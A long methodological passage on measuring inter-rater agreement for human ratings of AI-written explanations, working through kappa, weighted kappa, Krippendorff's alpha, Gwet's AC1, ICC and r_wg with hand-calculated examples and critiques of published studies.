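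None of these rules is absurd, but a high kappa within a pair shows only that both people followed the same rule. The university could easily make this mistake by capping the completeness score at 3 for any explanation without a formula. The cap would raise agreement, because anyone can spot a formula, but many methods don't need one. The rule about the standardisation formula is different, because it is based on what would happen to a student. To check its rules, the university could give a second group of specialists only the category definitions, have them write their own rules, and compare the two groups' scores on twenty explanations.

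Written guidelines may also fail to convey what raters learned by talking. Lee and colleagues gave each pair's finished guideline to crowd workers chosen for their high agreement with the researchers on a pilot. For information content, kappa among workers using the two successful pairs' guidelines was only 0.09 and 0.20. Some workers may have been careless, but the pairs may also have relied on understandings they never wrote down.

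Finally, researchers can raise agreement by removing raters who disagree with the others. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical filter to the ratings of their 276 untested workers. It estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers and drops workers whose estimate falls below a threshold.

| Competence threshold | Workers kept | Tasks still covered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
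| No filter | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 0.754 |

Many of these workers were probably careless, and removing them would have improved the data. But a filter that uses only the answers can't reliably distinguish a careless worker from a careful one with an unusual opinion, and removing either one raises alpha. At the strictest threshold, each task had an average of 1.2 workers left, so the alpha of 0.754 comes from the few tasks that still had at least two.

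It is safer to exclude raters on evidence other than their disagreement. In the longer task, one worker's scores matched nobody else's, so Zhang and colleagues checked the activity logs. They found that this person had usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article. This timing justified excluding the worker, which raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. By contrast, Rater C gave the cross-validation item a 2 for significance, and dropping C for disagreeing with A would remove the one person who had noticed the problem with measurements taken over time.

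Schmidt and colleagues were testing their own method of scoring search systems against a standard one, so they kept people with a stake in the result from deciding which raters to exclude. A separate team recruited the raters and controlled quality, and could exclude raters only on grounds unrelated to either method, such as failing attention checks or agreeing poorly with other raters. It excluded one person. Exactly one of the two methods matched the raters' preference in 185 comparisons, and the researchers' method was the one that matched in 72.4% of these. Restoring the excluded rater's 14 reviews changed the figure to 72.3%.

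Excluding fourteen reviews out of nearly a thousand was unlikely to change much, and readers can check this because the paper gives both figures. Excluding raters for poor agreement is still questionable, because it automatically raises agreement. A study that does this should recalculate both its agreement figure and its main result with the excluded raters restored. Schmidt and colleagues also left out each of the 46 remaining raters in turn. Alpha was 0.571 with all 46 and stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 when any one was left out, so no single rater was responsible for it.

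The university has only three raters, so it should have a replacement ready in case it loses one. It should write down its grounds for excluding a rater before rating begins.

### Rating the same item twice

To measure how consistent each rater is, researchers can have raters score some items a second time and compare the two sets of scores. This gives a rater's *self-agreement*, which can't be determined from agreement between raters. The university could slip ten of the sixty explanations back into each rater's pile two or three weeks after the first rating. At ten minutes per rating, the repeat ratings would take the three raters five hours in total.

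The result helps explain why raters disagree. Suppose A and C often differ on clarity. If each gives nearly the same scores the second time, they have stable but different standards, and the researchers should review the anchors or accept that the two value different things. If their own scores also change, much of the disagreement is noise, and rewriting their shared anchors may not help unless it also makes each rater more consistent.

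A rater's own inconsistency also limits how well their scores can match another rater's. If A's two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, C's do too, and the two raters' random errors are unrelated, then the expected correlation between A and C is at most about 0.6, even if they have identical standards. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then be close to that limit.

Memory can make raters look more consistent than they are. A rater who spotted the bad cross-validation tip will recognise it three weeks later and repeat the rating of 2, so less memorable explanations are better items to rate twice. Raters also must not discuss the items between the two ratings. The repeated ratings in Lee and colleagues' experiment don't measure self-agreement, because the pairs discussed the items before each new attempt.

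If a rater's second scores are mostly lower than the first, the rater has probably become stricter, and explanations that came late in that rater's order may have scored too low. Random ordering keeps this from consistently harming the same explanations. The university should also decide in advance to use only the first scores in the results, so that nobody can choose the more convenient set later.

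## Calculating agreement on five-level ratings

The university can use any of several common coefficients to calculate how closely its raters agree. These coefficients can differ by more than 0.3 on the same ratings. Nearly all of them compare the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but they measure those two quantities differently.

### The general form

To measure disagreement, researchers first assign a distance to each pair of levels. The simplest rule sets the distance at 0 if two scores match and 1 if they don't. The *observed disagreement*, Dₒ, is the average distance between two raters' scores for the same item.

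The *expected disagreement*, Dₑ, is what the average distance would be if the scores had nothing to do with the items. Imagine writing each of rater A's scores on a card, doing the same for rater B, shuffling both piles and pairing the cards at random. Each rater still uses every level as often as before, but the pairs no longer depend on what anyone read. The coefficient compares the two averages:

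coefficient = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The coefficient is 1 when the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0, and it falls to 0 when the raters disagree as much as expected by chance. A coefficient of 0.6 means the raters showed 40% of the disagreement expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa follows from the simplest distance rule. Let pₒ be the share of items on which the raters match and pₑ the share on which the shuffled cards would match. Then Dₒ is 1 − pₒ and Dₑ is 1 − pₑ, which gives

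kappa = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ) = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Artstein and Poesio explain the right-hand version in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved.

Weighted kappa estimates chance agreement the same way as unweighted kappa, but it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With *linear* weights, the size of a disagreement is the number of levels between the two scores. With *quadratic* weights, it is that number squared. Many papers express the same idea as partial credit. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating question-answering systems, gives the linear credit as 1 − |j − k| / (q − 1) for scores j and k on a scale with q levels. On a five-level scale, two scores one level apart get 0.75 of full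 credit with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same general form but a different idea of chance. All the raters' scores go into a single pile, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between two cards drawn from it. The distance rule depends on the kind of scale. For ordered levels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, bases it on how many scores lie between two levels:

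distance between levels c and k = (number of scores from c to k inclusive − half the number at c and k)²

Under this rule, two levels are far apart if raters often used the levels between them. The rule does not assume that the numbers 1 to 5 are evenly spaced. Researchers who are willing to assume even spacing can use the interval version of alpha, in which the distance is the squared difference between the two ratings.

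### Ten explanations worked by hand

Suppose raters A and B have scored ten explanations for clarity.

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The raters give the same rating to six explanations and are one level apart on the other four. Exact agreement is 60%, and agreement within one level is 100%. The chance correction depends on how often each rater used each level.

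| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times A used it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Times B used it | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Kappa depends on the chance that two shuffled cards show the same rating. The chance that both are 4s is 3/10 × 4/10, or 0.12. Adding the chances for all five levels gives 0 + 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.25. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47.

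For linear weighted kappa, the four near misses each contribute a distance of 1, so Dₒ is 4/10, or 0.40. Dₑ is the average distance across the hundred possible pairs of one of A's ten scores with one of B's ten. A's single 1 is one level from each of B's two 2s, two levels from each of the three 3s, three from each of the four 4s and four from the 5, a total of 24. The corresponding totals are 14 for A's 2, 24 for the three 3s, 24 for the three 4s and 32 for the two 5s. These add up to 118, so Dₑ is 1.18, and linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40 / 1.18 = 0.66.

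Quadratic weights leave the observed disagreement at 0.40, because no observed gap is larger than one level and the square of 1 is 1. But the wide gaps among the shuffled pairs count for much more, since a gap of four levels contributes 16. The hundred squared gaps add up to 228, so Dₑ is 2.28 and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40 / 2.28 = 0.82.

For ordinal alpha, the distances come from the row of totals. The distance between levels 3 and 4 is (6 + 7 − 6.5)², or 42.25. The distance between levels 1 and 2 is only (1 + 3 − 2)², or 4, because few scores are that low. The distance between levels 4 and 5 is 25. The ten explanations include one disagreement between 1 and 2, two between 3 and 4, and one between 4 and 5, so Dₒ is (4 + 42.25 + 42.25 + 25) / 10 = 11.35. Two scores drawn at random from the twenty are 64.79 apart on average, so alpha is 1 − 11.35 / 64.79 = 0.82.

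| Coefficient | Distance between two scores | Dₒ | Dₑ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 1 for any mismatch | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Linear weighted kappa | Levels apart | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Levels apart, squared | 0.40 | 2.28 | 0.82 |
| Ordinal alpha | Based on scores in between | 11.35 | 64.79 | 0.82 |

No pair of scores is more than one level apart, so the observed disagreement is the same for all three kappas. The difference between 0.47 and 0.82 comes entirely from the disagreement expected by chance. Random pairing would produce many gaps of two, three or four levels, and the more heavily a kappa weights those gaps, the higher the expected disagreement and the resulting kappa.

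Kappa also depends on how much the explanations vary in quality. Suppose two raters scored ten explanations using only 3s and 4s, five of each per rater, and again matched on six and were one level apart on four. Exact agreement is still 60% and agreement within one level 100%. But randomly pairing their scores would produce a match half the time and never a difference of more than one level, so all three kappas are 0.20. These raters were no more careless than A and B, but their explanations were closer in quality and therefore harder to tell apart.

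A five-level scale is ordered, so a weighted coefficient or ordinal alpha is usually a better choice than unweighted kappa. But standard weights don't reflect the uneven steps in a rubric such as the university's. Quadratic weights, for example, treat a disagreement between 2 and 3 on correctness the same as one between 4 and 5. If one boundary between levels matters most, the university can label each score as above or below it and calculate a separate kappa on those labels.

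### The same spread in real ratings

Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, built a system that detects poor peer reviews written by language models. To train and test it, they had 18 experts, all of whom had reviewed for leading machine-learning venues, score 1,800 model-written reviews on five levels. Two raters independently scored 90 of these reviews. They gave the same score to 52 (57.8%) and differed by one level on 35 and by two levels on 3, so they were within one level on 96.7%.

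Linear weighted kappa was 0.56 and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.73. Duan and Li report the quadratic figure in the main text and both in an appendix. The 0.73 is not comparable with a linear figure from another study, so a paper that reports only "weighted kappa" does not give enough information for a comparison.

The percentages are close to those for A and B, but both coefficients are lower, partly because of the three wider gaps and partly because the scores were less spread out. The expected squared gap, calculated back from the published kappas, was about 1.9, compared with 2.28 for A and B.

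Even a one-level difference can change a decision. Duan and Li treated a review as deficient if it scored below 4. The raters gave different scores to 38 reviews, and in 14 of these, only one of the two scores was below 4. The raters therefore agreed on whether a review was deficient in 84.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.64.

### Three or more raters

The university has three raters, but kappa compares only two at a time. The university could calculate weighted kappa for each pair and average the three results. Artstein and Poesio consider a coefficient designed for several raters better practice, but averaging usually gives a similar answer. In *SHOE* (2026), a computer-vision study in which five people scored items from 0 to 4, the average quadratic kappa over pairs was 0.590 and ordinal alpha was 0.566. The kappa for each pair is still worth reporting, because one rater who disagrees with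 the other two will lower two of the three figures but not the third.

Alpha is the most convenient choice when some ratings are missing, for example because a rater answered "cannot judge". Krippendorff illustrates it with four observers and twelve items, for which 7 of the 48 possible values are missing. An item with four values contributes more pairs than an item with two, so alpha gives each of its pairs less weight, and every value has the same influence. Alpha leaves out items with only one value. In Krippendorff's example, alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, so researchers who report alpha need to state which version they used.

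Fleiss' kappa is another coefficient for several raters. It requires the same number of ratings for every item, though not necessarily from the same people. It suits labels with no order, such as the type of error in an explanation. On five-level scores, it counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Artstein and Poesio point out that, despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is an older coefficient for two raters that, like alpha, pools their scores before estimating chance agreement.

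Pooling usually makes little difference. Alpha and Cohen's kappa are not quite mathematically equivalent for two raters and unordered labels, although *Counting on Consensus* describes them that way. For the ten clarity scores, the unordered version of alpha is 0.49 and kappa is 0.47, because alpha pools the scores and also adjusts for the small number of them. The gap widens when raters differ in strictness.

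### A rater who is always one level stricter

Suppose rater C scores each of the same ten explanations one level below B: 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2. The correlation between B's and C's scores is 1, although they never give the same score. Correlation measures only whether the scores rise and fall together, so subtracting a constant from every score leaves it unchanged.

| Measure | B and C |
|---|---|
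| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.28 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.63 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.56 |

If an explanation needs a rating of at least 4 to be published, B would approve five of the ten and C only one, so correlation is the wrong measure for that decision. C's strictness does no harm when choosing between two models, provided both raters score every explanation. Correlation, or a rank correlation such as Spearman's, then fairly summarizes how consistently the raters order the explanations, but its name should not suggest agreement.

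The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, comes in versions for both purposes. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between items, treating the levels as evenly spaced numbers. One common version for k raters is

ICC(3,1) = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + (k − 1) × MSₑ)

MSᵢ measures how much the items' average scores vary, and MSₑ measures the variation that remains after allowing for differences between items and between raters. ICC(3,1) ignores differences in the raters' average strictness, so it is 1 for B and C. ICC(2,1) adds a term for those differences and is 0.65 for the same pair. For A and B, who have the same average, ICC(3,1) is 0.82, equal to their quadratic kappa.

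Papers sometimes misdescribe the version of the ICC they use. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.84 and an ordinal alpha of 0.81 for three raters on a six-level scale, and says that the ICC measures the "absolute consistency" of their scores. But the formula in the paper is for ICC(3,1), which would still be 0.84 if one rater had been a full level stricter throughout. The alpha of 0.81 is better evidence that the raters used the scale the same way.

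*Counting on Consensus* recommends ICC(1,1) when different people rate different items, as they would if the university matched raters to the methods they know. All of these versions measure the reliability of a single rater's scores. Others, such as ICC(2,k), measure the reliability of several raters' average score, which is normally higher.

### When nearly every score is the same

Strong models produce mostly good explanations, so raters may give almost everything a 4 or 5. This skew makes chance agreement high, so kappa can be very low even when percentage agreement is very high.

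Suppose A and B each decide whether 100 explanations are safe to give to students.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 90 | 5 |
| A: unsafe | 5 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 90% of the explanations. But each rater calls 95% of them safe, so they would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 safe explanations and 45 unsafe ones, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

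Many statisticians call this a paradox, and some recommend coefficients that skew affects less. *Randolph's kappa* assumes that a rater guessing at random would use every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.5, and the coefficient for this table is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. *Gwet's AC1* uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* writes out:

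pₑ = (1 / (Q − 1)) × the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels

Q is the number of labels, and π is the share of all ratings that use a given label. Here pₑ is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. AC2 is a weighted form of AC1 for ordered levels.

The case for AC1 is that kappa discounts most matches as possible luck when raters find nearly every explanation safe, even if they read each one carefully and did not guess. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* describes pairs of clinicians who agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. One pair had a kappa of only 0.565 but an AC1 of 0.757, which the paper considers more in line with their percentage agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one of two outcomes accounts for more than 60% of cases, a condition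 that most ratings of a good model would meet. *ragR* notes that kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same label, because the expected disagreement is 0. AC1 still has a value in that case.

The case against AC1 is clearest when the rare label is the one that matters. Artstein describes searching a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for about 200 that record a gene being renamed. Two people who each marked 200, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text. AC1 would also be about 0.98, while kappa would be about −0.01. If the university wants to find its few dangerous explanations, AC1 would be misleading because it can be near 1 even when raters never identify the same one.

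AC1's estimate of chance agreement is also hard to justify here. If two raters each objected to five explanations at random, they would most likely produce the table above, which gives an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 estimates their chance agreement at 9.5%, but their random choices would match about 90% of the time.

Artstein and Poesio object to the model of chance in Randolph's kappa (which they call by an older name, S) because adding labels that nobody uses raises the coefficient. If the raters in the table had been offered five labels and had still used only two, Randolph's kappa would rise from 0.80 to 0.88, and AC1 would rise only from 0.89 to 0.90. Bologna and colleagues' high agreement figures for the correctness of single sentences were also based on Randolph's model of chance.

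Duan and Li's data contain a real example of skew. Their raters scored the reviews and also marked specific defects. For the defect "lack of constructiveness", they agreed on 94.4% of the 90 reviews, but kappa was −0.03. The published figures imply that one rater marked three reviews and the other marked two different ones. Kappa can still be high for a rare defect if the raters mark it in the same reviews. For unprofessional language, both raters marked the same eight reviews and disagreed about only one other, and kappa was 0.94.

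Low kappas from skewed data are still unstable. If A and B had shared just one of their five objections, with four separate ones each, kappa would have been 0.16 instead of −0.05. The original table suggests that the raters rarely see a problem, and it provides no evidence that they can identify the same problems. The university can convey both facts by printing the table. It can also have raters score some explanations with planted errors, so that there are enough unsafe texts to show whether the raters agree about them.

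Researchers who also report AC1 should not judge it by standards meant for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two are not comparable, so verbal labels such as "substantial" do not carry over. The study of personality disorders applies those labels to both.

### How precise the figure is

A coefficient calculated from a sample of items is an estimate, and a *confidence interval* shows how far it might be from the value for all such items. Researchers often calculate one with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the rated items, allowing an item to appear more than once, and recalculate the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

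For Cohen's kappa, a quick approximation treats chance agreement as fixed:

standard error ≈ √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ)

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the ten clarity scores, kappa is 0.47 and the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.87, so the ratings are compatible with almost no agreement and with very good agreement. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items. If sixty explanations gave the same percentages, the interval would be 0.30 to 0.63, and with 240 it would be 0.38 to 0.55.

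Many studies have two people rate only a small part of the material. By the same approximation, the interval for Duan and Li's pass-or-fail kappa of 0.64 is about 0.46 to 0.81. This interval may be too narrow, because the 90 reviews concern only ten papers, and reviews of the same paper may be easy or hard to judge for the same reasons. A bootstrap that resampled whole papers would account for this similarity.

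A confidence interval also doesn't apply to items unlike those in the double-rated subset. Duan and Li's subset appears to be their test set, since the two match in size and in the number of reviews with each defect. All 90 of those reviews came from one model, and 69% were free of defects, compared with 49% of the training reviews. Agreement might be higher or lower on the other reviews. If the university can afford second ratings for only some of its explanations, it should choose those explanations at random from the whole collection.

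*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports bootstrap intervals for ratings with very low agreement. The researchers recruited people online to compare three answers to each of 130 questions. One answer to each question came from a model instructed to manipulate the reader. Three people saw each question, picked the most and least manipulative answers, and scored all three answers for correctness.

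For four simple choices derived from these responses, such as whether the manipulative answer was worse than the ordinary one, alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04, and every interval included 0. One alpha of 0.04, for example, had an interval from −0.04 to 0.12. Alpha was 0.20 for the full ranking of the three answers (interval 0.13 to 0.27) and 0.12 for correctness (interval 0.06 to 0.19), so agreement on both was low but probably better than chance.

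Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the near-zero values largely to skew. Raters judged the manipulative answer worse than the ordinary one in 72% of cases, so two raters would agree about 60% of the time by chance. But this skew is mild and left plenty of room for higher agreement, and raters agreed only 59% of the time. Pairs of raters therefore showed no sign of noticing the same manipulative answers on this question. Eshuijs and colleagues use the 72% to claim that the manipulative answers seemed worse on the whole, which it can still support, but it can't support a claim about any particular answer.

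They also had only ten questions for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, and they call the alphas for individual kinds too noisy to interpret. The university would have the same problem if it split its sixty explanations by academic department.

A significance test is a poor substitute for a confidence interval. Duan and Li report a rank correlation of 0.69 between their two raters, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This rules out unrelated scores, which would be unlikely from two experts anyway, but it doesn't show whether agreement is high enough to rely on a single rater's score.

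### Four categories, four coefficients

Krippendorff states that alpha evaluates one variable at a time, and each of the university's categories is a separate variable. Raters may agree well on correctness but poorly on usefulness, so a reader who relies on the usefulness scores needs the alpha for usefulness.

Combining the categories can make raters appear to agree when they do not. Suppose a model writes fluent but unreliable explanations. Both raters give only 4s and 5s for clarity and only 1s and 2s for correctness, but their scores within each category are unrelated.

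| Category | Pairs of scores (A, B) | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4), (5, 5) | 0 |
| Correctness | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | 0 |
| All eight pairs together | | 0.90 |

The raters don't agree on which explanation is clearer or which is more correct. They agree only that the explanations deserve higher ratings for clarity than for correctness, and this raises the pooled coefficient. The same agreement would also raise a pooled alpha or ICC.

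Averaging each rater's four scores before calculating agreement can hide disagreement. If A gives an explanation a 5 for correctness and a 2 for clarity, B does the reverse, and their other two scores are the same, their averages match even though they disagree about correctness and clarity.

Averaging the separate coefficients is less misleading but still hides the weakest category. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports an ordinal alpha of 0.91 for a panel of five judges, but its separate figures for nine qualities include one below 0.80. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people scored the evidence and justifications that three models produced for fact-checked claims. Alpha averaged 0.157 across six categories, but ranged from −0.043 for the coherence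 of the justification to 0.419 for its correctness.

The choice of coefficient mattered even more in that study. AC2 for the same ratings was between 0.653 and 0.877. The paper attributes the low alphas to a lack of variation in the scores. On coherence, the raters' scores differed by an average of only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 92% of pairs were within one point. The paper's explanation is reasonable, but the researchers had also averaged each rater's scores for the three models before calculating agreement. If the raters agreed about which model was best, the averaging removed that agreement along with the differences between models. Calculating alpha on the original scores would have shown whether this happened.

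Each coefficient also needs its own interval. If the university finds an alpha of 0.70 for correctness and 0.60 for clarity on sixty explanations, the intervals will probably overlap considerably. To test the difference, it should resample whole explanations, calculate both alphas from each new sample, and find the interval for their difference. This accounts for both alphas coming from the same explanations and raters.

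### Agreement on a single item

Kappa and alpha describe a whole set of ratings. The *within-group agreement index*, r_wg, describes how closely several raters agree on one item. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, gives the formula:

r_wg = 1 − S² / σ²

S² is the variance of the raters' scores for the item, and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose every level equally often. For a scale with A levels, σ² is (A² − 1) / 12, which is 2 for five levels. The index is 1 if all raters give the same score and 0 if their scores vary as much as random choices would.

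For the cross-validation item, the three raters gave 5, 5 and 4 for clarity, so the variance is 0.33 and r_wg is 0.83. They gave 2, 2 and 4 for correctness (r_wg = 0.33) and 5, 3 and 2 for significance (r_wg = −0.17). Some researchers reset negative values to 0, but O'Neill points out that this discards information, since a negative value can mean that raters have split into opposing camps. The index is rough with only three raters, but it is a quick way to find the explanations whose comments the university should read first.

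An average r_wg over many items is not a substitute for alpha, because r_wg is calculated separately for each item, without comparing items. Even if every rater gave every explanation a 4, r_wg would be 1 for every item. Items with very high or very low average scores also tend to have a high r_wg, because scores near either end of the scale have less room to differ.

Some versions use an even more generous baseline, comparing S² with the largest possible variance instead of the variance expected from random choices. On five levels the largest variance is 4, which occurs when half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 5. With this baseline, raters who choose levels completely at random average 0.5 instead of 0.

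Alam, Bhatia and colleagues describe using this baseline in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) for 8,617 machine-generated and human-written texts. Two people scored each text in four categories with five levels. The paper reports overall agreement of 0.84, which it describes as high. The same variance would give 0.68 if measured against random choices. The average score was 4.33, so skew may account for much of the agreement. Two raters who ignored the texts and randomly gave a 5 in 50% of cases, a 4 in 40% and a 3 in 10% would average 0.89. The raters in the study probably did read the texts, but agreement of 0.84 is not evidence that they could tell good texts from bad ones.

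Agreement was lowest for paraphrases, at 0.73, which Alam and colleagues attribute partly to the task's subjectivity. Paraphrases also had the lowest average score, 3.84, and so the most room for raters to differ. Calculating alpha for each task and category would help separate these explanations.

Another version of r_wg combines several categories into one figure, which rises with the number of categories even if the raters agree no better. With an average variance of 1.5, r_wg for a single category is 0.25. Combining four such categories gives 0.57, and O'Neill reports 0.77 for ten. He also traces the common rule that 0.70 is sufficient agreement to little more than a phone call.

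## Interpreting agreement when judgements are subjective

Suppose the university's raters finish rating the sixty explanations, and ordinal alpha is 0.72 for correctness, 0.65 for completeness, 0.55 for clarity and 0.35 for usefulness. Researchers usually judge whether such agreement is high enough to use the scores by citing a published threshold, but the people who proposed these thresholds made only modest claims for them.

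### Where the thresholds come from

Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known labels for kappa values in 1977, in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists had sorted patients by their likelihood of having multiple sclerosis. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is adequate for any particular purpose.

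Krippendorff set stricter limits in his textbook *Content Analysis*. He advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. He also said the standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion, but papers that quote the two numbers tend to omit this condition.

Landis and Koch's scale and Krippendorff's limits can lead to opposite verdicts on the same score. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students judge whether points in conference reviews rested on misreadings of the paper. They call the median alpha of 0.489 moderate, as Landis and Koch would, but by Krippendorff's limits it is too low even for tentative conclusions.

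The label also depends on the coefficient. In the earlier example, the same two raters' ten clarity scores gave kappas from 0.47 (moderate) to 0.82 (almost perfect), depending on the weights. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged whether individual criticisms of papers were correct. For the same 908 pairs of judgements, the paper reports a kappa of 0.28, labelled fair, and an AC1 of 0.82, labelled almost perfect.

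Even with a fixed coefficient, how much agreement is needed depends on what the scores are for. If the university withholds every explanation that scores below 3 for correctness, one mistaken score can leave a student with a method that doesn't work, and an alpha of 0.72 may be too low. If it only wants to know which of two models explains methods better on average, much of the raters' random error cancels out over sixty explanations, so a lower alpha is enough as long as the disagreements don't favour one of the models.

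Very high agreement can be a bad sign when raters judge a quality that people reasonably see differently. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

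### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An alpha of 0.35 shows how much the raters disagreed but not why. The reason matters because different causes of disagreement need different remedies, and some need no remedy.

Suppose one of the sixty items explains multiple imputation to students. This method fills each gap in a data set several times with plausible values, analyses every completed version and combines the results. According to the explanation, the method works whatever the reason for the gaps. That is wrong for the standard procedure, which can give biased results if, for example, people with high incomes tend to leave the income question blank and nothing else in the data identifies them. The explanation also gives the wrong date for the method's invention, which lowers its score by one level. Rater A gives the explanation a 4 for correctness, and rater C gives it a 2.

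| Possible cause | What happened | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A skimmed the false sentence | A scores the item again without seeing C's score | A notices the error and lowers the score |
| Missing knowledge | A read the sentence and believed it | A writes a reason for the score | The reason mentions only the date, and A is surprised to learn of the error |
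| Unclear rubric | A saw the error but counted it as a missing precaution | The researchers compare reasons and scores across categories | Both raters describe the same fault, but A has taken the points off completeness |
| Different strictness | A was unsure how serious the error was and chose the milder score | The researchers compare the raters' averages over all sixty items | A's average is well above C's, and subtracting the difference removes much of the disagreement |
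| Different views of what matters | A thinks such gaps are too rare in students' data to worry about | A and C discuss the item after all scores are in | Each understands the other's reason, and neither changes the score |

Disagreements in one study can have several causes, so the university should sort a random sample of them this way before it rewrites the rubric or replaces a rater. The checks are also less clear-cut in practice than in a table.

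A second look is most informative if the rater doesn't know what scores the others gave. Ryu and colleagues had three people score each item on five levels, then returned the items whose highest and lowest scores were at least two levels apart. Each person rechecked these items alone and changed a score only if it was clearly a mistake. This is a good way to find slips because nobody can give in to a colleague. However, mistakes that all three raters shared were not rechecked. A rater who knows that an item is disputed may also start to doubt a defensible score. The university could avoid this by mixing in some items on which its raters agreed. As with discussion, the original scores are the ones to use for measuring agreement.

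Careful raters also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one level and 25% fell by one. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. If they are close to typical, though, many one-level differences between raters on such qualities are no larger than the differences between a single rater's scores about three months apart.

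People may invent their written reasons after they have scored. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to describe the criteria they had used, then gave the descriptions to a language model to predict each expert's scores. For seven of the nine experts, the predictions were worse when the model was given the criteria than when it was given only the expert's background. The model was small and is now old, so it may have used the criteria badly. But the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, and the researchers suspect that some of the criteria were rationalisations. The university should therefore ask raters for a one-sentence reason with each low score, while they still have the text open.

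Disagreements caused by missing knowledge tend to cluster around particular raters. Ryu and colleagues used five groups of three raters, each group covering a different topic in AI, and recorded how close each paper was to each rater's own work. When they examined the disagreements by hand, most came from the two raters who were least familiar with their papers' subjects. Those raters' groups had the lowest alphas, 0.254 and 0.357. Publication counts were a poorer guide to agreement. The group with the fewest publications per person (1.3 on average) had a higher alpha than the group with the most (6.7), at 0.580 compared with 0.489. Five groups are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the earlier point that a venue's eligibility rule doesn't show whether a rater knows the subject of a particular item.

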